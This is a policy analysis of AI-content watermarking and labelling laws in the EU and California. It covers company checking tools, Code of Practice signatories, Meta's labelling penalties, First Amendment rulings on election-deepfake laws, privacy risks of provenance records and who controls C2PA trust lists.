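The first test after the laws took effect looked at a different duty, that of offering the public a tool for recognising a company's own AI output. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS examined thirteen companies that make AI images, video or audio, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as smaller firms such as Midjourney, HeyGen and Suno. Seven did not appear to have such a tool. Of the six tools that existed, only one recognised every image its maker's generator had produced.

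Indicator says the absence of the seven tools appears to breach current law. The case was stronger in California than in the EU, where systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to Morrison Foerster, California has accepted third-party tools since 30 September. A company that was breaking the state's law in August could therefore have complied in October without building its own tool.

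The tools that did exist had obvious gaps. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's tool failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview. EBU Spotlight's staff found that Google's tool failed to detect a Google AI image that had been photographed on a screen.

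Video gets less support than pictures. OpenAI's tool does not accept it, so journalists have been submitting screenshots from clips. Meta's tool accepts videos only up to 50 megabytes, and TikTok's and Google's accept up to 100. At 20 megabits a second, a typical rate for high-definition phone footage, 50 megabytes is 20 seconds of video. A journalist with a longer clip would have to cut or compress it, which can weaken the watermark.

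### Who signed the EU Code

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. About 190 of the 266 had signed by the end of July, just before the duties began.

The total overstates how much of the industry is involved. The signatories of the marking section include Barcelona's provincial council and the airline Lufthansa. Seven offices of the advertising agency McCann each signed the labelling section, as did the National Bank of Romania. Their commitments may be useful, but none of them supplies a leading video generator.

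Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the marking section. Many other companies with video generators are missing from the November list:

| Missing from the marking section | Video generator |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok Imagine |
| Runway | Gen-4.5 |
| Kuaishou | Kling |
| ByteDance | Seedance |
| Alibaba | Wan |
| MiniMax | Hailuo |
| Lightricks | LTX |

Luma, Pika, Midjourney, Stability AI and HeyGen are missing too. Viewers in DF26 could not distinguish LTX 2.3's clips from real footage, and Seedance 2.0's clips fooled most reviewers in RA-Bench.

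A company that has not signed may still mark its output. Adobe, a founder of C2PA, has not signed. Neither has TikTok's owner ByteDance, though in summer 2026 it released a checking tool that covers TikTok, the editing app CapCut and several of its other products. The law also binds non-signatories, but anyone who wants to know whether they comply will have to test each product.

### Enforcement so far

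Neither European authorities nor California's attorney general appears to have fined anyone for unmarked content by early December 2026. This is unsurprising in the EU, where the marking duty had covered older systems for only a few days. Some national regulators were barely ready. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), cites an announcement by Poland's digital ministry that the country's AI office began work on 28 October and was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies, order them to fix violations, shut down systems and impose fines.

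Unfinished standards may slow enforcement further. In July, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, and 凤凰网 described the standards as still in preparation in December. A company accused of using a weak watermark can argue that nobody has told it how strong a watermark must be. Regulators would probably find it easier to win cases against companies that use no mark at all.

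In California, the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can enforce the Act, as Gonzalez notes in Compliance Week. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. However, the subpoena Bonta served on OpenAI in September concerned a security incident, not marking.

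China's rules are older and should provide the best record of what compulsion achieves, but nobody seems to have published an audit of Chinese platforms comparable to Indicator's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' practices, cites the Chinese labelling standard as grounds for a "Yes". The standard establishes what a company must do, but it doesn't show how many of the company's clips carry a mark. A researcher could learn a good deal by generating a few hundred clips with Chinese tools and posting them on Chinese platforms.

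### What followed the December deadline

On 2 December, the day the EU's extension for older systems ended, Meta began to penalise undisclosed AI content. Posts with realistic AI images, video or audio lose their place in recommendations if Meta detects them and the creator has not labelled them. The creator can regain that place by disclosing the AI or winning a review. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook will also restrict the whole profile or Page of a repeat offender. In its earlier guidance, Meta had said only that it might impose penalties.

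The date suggests that the EU's deadline prompted the change, but Instagram's rule does not fit that explanation very well. The EU's marking duty falls on AI companies and does not require a platform to penalise users who post other companies' clips. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta giving a different reason, that people had told it "this kind of transparency matters to them". Companies rarely credit regulators for a new policy, so that statement is weak evidence too.

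Meta had also been moving in this direction for months. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that Instagram introduced a label for AI personas in May and said using it would not affect recommendations. From the end of August, Instagram stopped recommending accounts built around an AI persona if they did not use a new version of the label. The December rule extended this penalty to individual posts. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) notes that the duty to label is new only for still images, so for video only the penalty has changed.

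How much the penalty changes will depend on how often Meta detects undisclosed clips. Suppose it catches one in seven, about the share that Instagram labelled in March, and that a clip it catches loses 80% of its views. A creator who hides the AI can then expect to lose

1/7 × 80% ≈ 11%

of the clip's audience. If the creator thinks a label would drive away more viewers than that, hiding the AI still pays, leaving aside the penalty for repeat offenders. If Meta caught two-thirds of undisclosed clips, the expected loss would be 53%, and few labels would cost that much. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much unlabelled AI content its platforms already carry.

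### Would the companies have done it anyway?

People who credit the market can point to many tools that came before the laws. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other companies began developing Content Credentials in 2021. OpenAI put them on Sora's videos from launch. Well before August 2026, Google was marking everything its video models produced and had given journalists a tool to read the marks. YouTube cited what its users value when it moved its AI labels into plain view in May. Most platforms labelled a larger share of Indicator's posts in March 2026 than in October 2025, even though neither the EU's nor California's duties had begun.

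The weakness of this argument is that companies knew the requirements were coming, because the EU and California had both passed their laws in 2024. A company that expects a duty in 2026 will start building in 2025, so the laws may have caused some of the improvement before the deadlines. The market explanation also does not easily account for the platforms' poor results. Reading a standard record at upload is much easier than inventing a watermark, yet Instagram labelled one file in seven after Meta had spent two years describing labels as a priority. IPTC's managing director told Indicator that "Tech platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and attributed the delay to a lack of will.

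The timing supports the view that regulation changed what firms did. Meta and TikTok released public checking tools in the summer of 2026, and Indicator found that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google announced on 24 July that it had signed the Code, and Meta did so on 28 July, though both criticised the wider direction of the rules. A company that criticises a regime as it joins probably would not have joined for its own reasons. Meta's revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate the maximum EU fine it faced would be nearly $7 billion.

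AI-written text is a useful comparison because customers have little reason to want a hidden mark in their own prose. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude as the EU's duties took effect. If companies marked content only because customers wanted it, it would be odd for them to extend marking to text.

Companies voluntarily built marks for their own products, but most were slow to add the features that mainly help outsiders, such as reading rivals' marks and letting the public check for the company's own. Google's early checking tool is the main exception. A legal duty can add most to these features, and the summer's new tools suggest that it has already added something, although their poor accuracy suggests that the companies aimed to have something in place by the deadline. David Evan Harris, who helped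 write California's Act, drew a stronger conclusion, telling Indicator that its March results showed that voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has a stake in that conclusion, and it is too sweeping, since OpenAI and Google did mark most of the files in question.

### What a fair comparison would need

No one has yet measured the same thing before and after the laws. The Post and Indicator's first two audits tested whether platforms labelled AI content, while the August test looked at AI companies' checking tools.

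Even the two Indicator audits are hard to compare, because a platform's score depends heavily on which generators the tester uses. LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, whose tools supplied a third of the files. If Meta's tools had supplied half, LinkedIn would have scored 50%, and if they had supplied none, it would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would use the same generators in the same proportions each time, or report the results for each generator separately.

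An audit would also need clips from many generators. Posting a hundred more clips from one generator adds little when a platform labels either all of them or none, so an auditor who can post 500 clips would learn more from 20 clips from each of 25 generators than from 100 clips from each of five. The auditor should check each file for marks before and after upload, and also post some real footage to see whether the platform labels it wrongly.

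A comparison group would help separate the laws from the general trend. The EU's staggered dates provide one, because systems launched after 2 August had to mark their output at once while older ones had four more months. Suppose the share of marked clips from older systems rose from 40% in November to 70% in January, while the share from newer systems, whose duties had not changed, rose from 80% to 85%. The estimated effect of the December deadline would be

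(70 − 40) − (85 − 80) = 25 percentage points

This would still miss anything companies did in anticipation, so it would be a cautious estimate. It would also require clips generated and saved before 2 December.

The best opportunity to test whether compulsion changes what platforms do will come when California's duty to display provenance data begins on 1 January 2027. An audit in December 2026 and an identical one in the spring could measure the duty's effect. Some companies will act before then, and Hutchinson reports that X was already testing automatic AI labels in November. Washington state plans similar requirements from January, according to Gonzalez, which would make it harder to tell which law caused a change, but not whether compulsion did.

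### Models and people the rules do not reach

Critics of marking laws argue that forgers will simply use tools that don't comply. Open-weight video models make this easy. Watermarking is often a separate step that runs after the model generates the video, and a person who runs the model at home can delete that step. Some developers train the model itself to produce the mark, which is harder to undo, but users don't have to choose those models.

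The EU's rules also cover foreign services offered in the EU. A regulator can put pressure on a large company with European customers and revenue, but it has much less power over a small website abroad that lets anyone make a clip and then disappears.

Supporters reply that most people who make fakes use whatever is popular and easy. Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* describes an NBC News analysis of 21 AI videos of supposed Ukrainian soldiers who seemed unwilling to fight or ready to surrender. The clips spread on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X. Journalists linked at least some of them to Sora 2, a mainstream American product, although one might expect wartime propaganda to come from skilled operators with their own models. Many of the videos had mistakes in the uniforms, and only eight included spoken Ukrainian, so their makers do not seem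 to have taken much care.

Journalists' reports are good evidence that mainstream tools produce some harmful fakes, but not of what share they produce. A clip with a known generator's logo or mark is easier to trace than one from a private copy of an open-weight model, so the cases journalists report will lean towards mainstream tools. Journalists are also more likely to notice careless fakes than careful ones. There is no reliable count of how many harmful clips each tool has produced.

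A rule could therefore cover nearly all synthetic video and still miss much of the harm. Suppose 900 of 1,000 synthetic clips come from tools that comply, but only 25 of the 50 seriously harmful ones do.

| | Synthetic clips with a mark | Harmful clips with a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches tools | 90% | 50% |
| Ten makers of harmful clips switch to an unmarked model | 89% | 30% |

An audit of ordinary clips would barely detect the switch. This is a reason to test marking laws on known harmful fakes as well as on clips researchers make themselves. The numbers here are invented, though, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

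Even at 30%, marks would let platforms label 15 harmful clips that might otherwise spread unlabelled. That could matter a lot if one of them went viral. A New York Times report carried by The Star (2025) describes an unlabelled TikTok video in which a voice that sounded like President Trump's berated his Cabinet over documents about Jeffrey Epstein. More than 3 million people viewed it within days.

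For some of the worst fakes, the EU now bans the AI systems that make them instead of relying on marks. Since 2 December it has banned systems that make realistic intimate images or video of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the ban applies to a provider if the system is intended to make such material, or if such output is foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to mark. The ban gives companies a reason to prevent these images from being made, but like the marking rules, it will be hard to enforce on models that people have already downloaded.

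Article 50 doesn't cover private users either, but platforms' own rules can fill part of that gap. Meta's December penalty applies to anyone who posts realistic AI video without disclosing it, including the person who made the Miami flood clip for fun. So the EU can require the generator's maker to mark the clip, and Meta can penalise the person who posts it without telling viewers it is AI-generated. This works only if the mark survives until the clip reaches Meta and Meta reads it, and in March Meta's own app was the worst of the five at reading marks.

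## What rules cost in speech, privacy and control

A rule broad enough to cover most forgers will also cover comedians. The police may be able to find whoever filmed a clip by using the same detailed record that proves it is real. Somebody also has to decide whose records count. Supporters of marking and labelling have replies to all three objections, but the replies are more convincing for some rules than for others.

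### Bans and compelled labels in US law

The First Amendment limits both what American governments can forbid people to say and what they can make people say. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to either kind of law if it depends on the content of the speech, so the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive this test.

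Courts are more lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention the costs. Unlike a ban on advertising, a required disclosure gives customers more information, and the advertiser loses little by stating a fact.

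*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or NIFLA, showed the limits of that exception. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, this content-based rule required a particular message and probably violated the First Amendment. The Court also rejected a notice for unlicensed centres as too burdensome. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

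A third test, named after the *Central Hudson* case, falls between the other two in strictness. Whether a rule requiring AI labels survives in court depends heavily on which of the three the judge applies.

| Test | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and burdens speech no more than necessary | Judges rejected California's and Hawaii's election-deepfake laws |
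| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary | California's law on disclosing AI training data survived a first challenge |
| *Zauderer*, for some commercial disclosures | The statement is factual, uncontroversial, relevant and not unduly burdensome | Ohio could make the lawyer mention court costs |

### Why the election-deepfake laws fell

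In July 2024 the political parodist Christopher Kohls posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris said things she had never said. Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's response that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". That September, Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes.

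California's AB 2839 applied within 120 days of an election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). It banned digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if the media was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in the result. Satire was legal only with a disclaimer. Anyone who received a banned clip could sue the person who posted or reposted it.

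That last provision could have ruined satirists. If two million people watch a parody and one in a million sues, the maker can expect two lawsuits. At $20,000 each, defending them would cost $40,000, even if both suits fail.

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in preventing this. But the state's law punished fakes that harmed a candidate and allowed fakes that flattered one, so it favoured some viewpoints over others. Mendez also thought California had narrower options, such as banning only lies about when and where to vote, or allowing only candidates actually harmed by a fake to sue.

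The disclaimer requirement for satire failed too. Mendez found that a disclaimer of the required size would often fill the whole screen, and wrote that it "would kill the joke". The law was also too vague. When Mendez asked whether it covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer would not take a position.

Counter-speech works less well than the judge assumed. He cited expert evidence that Community Notes and the chatbot Grok already offered fact-checking at scale, but NewsGuard tested Grok five months later and found it very poor at recognising AI video. The ruling doesn't depend on Grok, since California had to prove that alternatives would fail and had not done so.

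The second law, AB 2655, would have required platforms to remove certain user-reported deepfakes of candidates. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked the law because it conflicted with Section 230, not on free speech grounds. Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

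A judge also struck down Hawaii's law, although it covered only advertisements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the January ruling. A video could avoid the ban if it cited any original footage and carried a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The judge thought Hawaii could teach voters to spot fakes instead. The state's expert agreed that this would help and objected mainly to the cost. Neither expert seems to have mentioned that lessons about deepfakes might also make people doubt real footage, as Clark and Lewandowsky's general reminder did.

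In September 2026, a federal judge ruled that Montana's deepfake law was probably unconstitutional too. The law required a disclaimer on AI-generated ads within 60 days of an election if they were meant to injure a candidate or party or deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Like AB 2839, it mainly burdened negative messages.

### The Minnesota cases

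Since 2023, it has been a crime in Minnesota to share a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. No court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, asked the courts to suspend Minnesota's election deepfake law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in February. Kohls could not sue because he labels his videos as parody, so they are not deepfakes under the law. Franson could sue because she had shared the Harris video without a label, but she had voted for the law and waited 16 months to challenge it.

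X brought its own case in 2025. The judge put X's free-speech claims on hold until the Kohls appeal was over, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That December she also rejected its Section 230 claim. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains that X had no evidence that it shared deepfakes with the intent that the law requires. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by Kohls's lawyers, says the Kohls case has since been on hold for possible coordination with X's. (A separate suit by xAI, which Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, discusses, concerns Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images.)

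The Eighth Circuit's reading gives parodists in Minnesota a strong reason to label their work, though they aren't required to. But a label protects people only while it stays on the work. X users reshared the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and anyone who reposted it without the label, as Franson did, might have been breaking the law.

### What the rulings imply for marks

None of these cases concerned a duty only to mark a file's origin. California's hidden disclosures also differ from its satire disclaimer in ways that should help the state in court. AI companies must add the disclosures whatever a clip's subject or viewpoint. The disclosures record which system made the file and when, and they take up no space on the screen.

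A March 2026 ruling offers some support. xAI had challenged a California law requiring AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps customers compare products. He applied the *Central Hudson* test and left the law in force, but said there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win later. xAI has appealed.

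The analogy is imperfect because a training summary is posted on the company's website, while a mark is embedded in a customer's video. A parodist could argue that a political video is not an advertisement for the generator, so the state is compelling political speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, includes watermarks among its objections to compelled disclosure in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, and wants states to enforce existing fraud and defamation laws first. A defender of the rule could reply that an invisible mark does not alter the joke, and that the company, not the parodist, has to add it.

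Visible labels are harder to defend in court, even when they are accurate. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts are more sceptical of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that simply explain how it works. "AI-generated" sounds like an explanation, but the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues suggests that viewers may treat it as a warning. Goodman and colleagues worry that labels will stigmatise parody if people come to equate AI with deception. California's decision to drop the optional visible label therefore reduced the legal risk, but it also reduced the information that viewers get. The requirement that platforms show users what a clip's record contains, which takes effect in January, looks more vulnerable to legal challenge than the hidden mark.

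EU law gives governments more room to require disclosure. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, it requires only a disclosure that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". In the EU, Kohls, who earns money from his videos, would probably have to disclose his use of AI, but he would not have to cover the screen with a label.

The word "evidently" is the weak point, because a parody that fools many viewers may not qualify for the lighter duty. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' parodies for real recordings. Deadpan humour, which a label damages most, could therefore have to carry the most prominent label.

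Private rules avoid the constitutional problem because the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show and label in its main feed are themselves protected speech. But a comedian whose clip is dropped from Instagram's recommendations still loses viewers, as they would if a state had ordered it, and no court will review whether Meta could have used a narrower penalty. The comedian can at least post the clip elsewhere without risking a fine or a criminal charge.

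### What a signed record reveals

A signed record does not have to name the person holding the camera, but its other details can identify them. Suppose 500 people attend a protest, and the record for one clip gives the phone model and the exact time. If 4% of the crowd carry that model, 20 people could have filmed it. If the record also gives the location to within a few metres, police with their own footage of the crowd may be able to narrow the 20 down to one.

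In its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, the human-rights group WITNESS warned that tools for proving authenticity could also aid surveillance, and could exclude people with old or modified phones and those for whom sharing the data is dangerous. WITNESS later helped C2PA study the possible harms of its standard. It has argued that a record should describe how people and software made a clip, not who made it.

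That principle suits AI content well, since viewers of a generated clip mainly need to know that AI made it. It is harder to apply to footage of a killing, because a court will want to know where and when someone filmed it, and those details are the most likely to expose the witness.

The simplest way to protect privacy is to leave out identifying details. C2PA makes identity optional, and a phone can sign a clip without recording its location. But a certificate can also identify someone. If a phone signed everything with the same certificate, police could match an anonymous protest clip to a holiday picture on the owner's public account. Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new key and certificate for each photograph.

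A second protection is redaction, which lets an editor delete the location from an earlier entry in the record. The new entry then shows that something is missing, but not what. The old signature is still valid because it covers the hash of the location, not the location itself.

An attacker could work out the location from that hash if the software hashed the entry alone. A city 30 kilometres square contains nine million squares measuring 10 metres by 10, and an ordinary laptop could hash all of those locations in seconds or minutes to find the one that matches. C2PA's format therefore lets software mix a long random number into the entry before hashing it, which makes guessing impractical. Redaction also doesn't affect copies of the original file that are already in circulation.

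A witness can instead give the complete original to a newsroom or human-rights group, which signs and publishes a copy without the sensitive details. Viewers then have to trust the group, and the witness has to trust it to resist a police demand for the original.

California's rules include some privacy protections. The 2028 rule for cameras and phones requires that users have a choice about provenance data, and the required details do not include a name or location. Morrison Foerster explain that SB 1000 generally bars AI companies' checking tools from displaying personal information found in a file unless the person it concerns has expressly consented. The companies cannot keep or share personal information from the tool's users beyond what the law strictly requires. They also cannot require people to provide more personal information than the companies need before using the tool or the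 generator.

These limits protect people who submit sensitive clips for checking, but they cover only AI companies. C2PA is an open standard, so a police force can read a record with free software, without using an AI company's tool.

Voluntary systems are not necessarily more private. Bray found that Pixel 10 owners could not stop the phone from tagging their photographs. Market pressure could also make it harder to withhold details. If picture desks stopped buying clips without a time and place, a freelancer in a dangerous country would have to reveal both or lose the sale.

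### Who controls the trust list

C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Its steering committee has included Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, Truepic and the BBC. Several of these organisations sell AI generators, cameras or verification services, so they help set the terms on which their competitors can join.

Much of the cost of getting a product approved by C2PA is about the same however many devices the maker sells. A hypothetical cost of $50,000 would add $50 to the price of each camera for a firm that sells 1,000, and half a cent to the price of each phone for a firm that sells ten million. The developer of a free app for activists has no sales to cover the cost.

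A freelance witness can get a trusted signature on her clips without applying to C2PA, and at no extra charge, if her phone is an approved model. If the phone is old or she has modified its software, checking tools will not treat her signature as trusted, even if she has a record of honesty.

Keeping the list selective helps keep out forgers, but a checking tool can consult other lists alongside C2PA's. A group of newsrooms could therefore vouch for local reporters whose equipment does not qualify. That would help them with professional buyers more than with the public, because most people will see whatever their platform's default list accepts.

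Websites have used similar lists for decades, and one case shows how governments might try to use them. In 2019 Kazakhstan told internet users to install a certificate that would have let the state read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple changed their browsers to reject it. Private control of the list protected Kazakh users, but it also meant that three American organisations overruled a government.

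A government that controlled a list of approved video sources could discredit footage without forging anything or proving that a clip was fake. It could approve only state broadcasters and people who had registered under their real names, then require platforms to label everyone else's footage "unverified". A clip of soldiers firing on a crowd would carry that label, while the army's version would carry the official mark.

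India nearly gave its government a comparable power over news. Rules issued in 2023 would have let an official unit mark online reports about government business as fake, false or misleading. Platforms that kept marked reports up would have risked losing their legal protection. The satirist Kunal Kamra challenged the rules, and the Bombay High Court struck them down in September 2024.

Officials can also dismiss real footage without any system of marks. In September 2025 President Trump said a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI-generated. According to the Associated Press, his staff had already indicated it was real, and an official had explained it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Little was at stake, and the earlier statement made Trump's claim easy to rebut. A witness who filmed a shooting would find such a claim harder to rebut if the same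 officials also ran the register of authentic footage.

Laws that rely on private standards avoid giving officials this power, but they make the private list more important. California's reliance on industry standards, for example, favours C2PA in practice. It would be sensible to require whoever keeps such a list to publish its reasons for rejecting or removing anyone and to allow an independent appeal.

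### Correcting a wrong label

If somebody wrongly labels a freelancer's flood footage as AI-generated, her options depend on who made the mistake.

| Who mislabelled the clip | Quickest remedy | If that fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that sells verification | Show the buyer the original file, or find another buyer | Sue over the false statement | She has no contract with the firm and may have to prove her loss |
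| A platform | Reject the label or ask for a review | In the EU, possibly go to an independent dispute body | The platform judges its own mistake first |
| A state | Ask the regulator to withdraw the claim | Ask a court to overturn the decision or the law | Court cases are slow, and a win may protect only those who sued |

A verification firm's customer is the newsroom that paid for the check, so the firm has little reason to answer a woman whose clip it wrongly rejects. But its mistake affects only buyers who rely on it, and another picture desk may reach a different conclusion. This market remedy fails if most buyers use the same firm, or if she never learns why nobody wanted the clip.

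A platform can correct its own mistakes fastest. YouTube would let her reject most automatic labels, and Meta offers a review of its December penalty. A lawsuit is less promising. In 2022 a federal judge in California dismissed the journalist John Stossel's defamation suit over fact-checking labels on two of his Facebook videos, partly because the labels expressed opinions. "AI-generated" is a more factual claim than "missing context", so her suit might have a somewhat better chance, but she would still have to show that the platform was at fault.

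If a platform removes or demotes a user's post, the EU's Digital Services Act lets the user complain to the platform for free and take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. The Act is less clear about labels that do not reduce a post's reach, so a user whose clip Meta labelled would have a stronger case if Meta had also stopped recommending it.

Appeals correct only the mistakes that people notice and contest. In the earlier example of a million uploads, a detector wrongly flagged 49,000 real clips. If the platform labelled them all and one owner in ten appealed, reviewers spending two minutes on each appeal could correct 4,900 labels in about 163 hours. The other 44,100 labels would remain. Lowering the false positive rate would help the owners of those clips far more than improving the appeals process would.

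A speaker has rights against a state that she lacks against a company. A court can stop officials from enforcing a rule and make them justify it in public. Satirists got a preliminary order against California's law within weeks of its signing. But the final order protects only the three named plaintiffs. Montana's covers only one former legislator and his political committee, according to *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026).

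The Montana case also shows that a speaker can face complaints and delay before winning. Three complaints about the committee's AI-illustrated mailers remained open until the state's regulator found the pictures exempt as satire, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, an account by the committee's lawyers. The judge's order came seven weeks before the general election, in time for the committee's next advertisements. A freelancer whose flood footage has value for only a day or two would need an answer much sooner.
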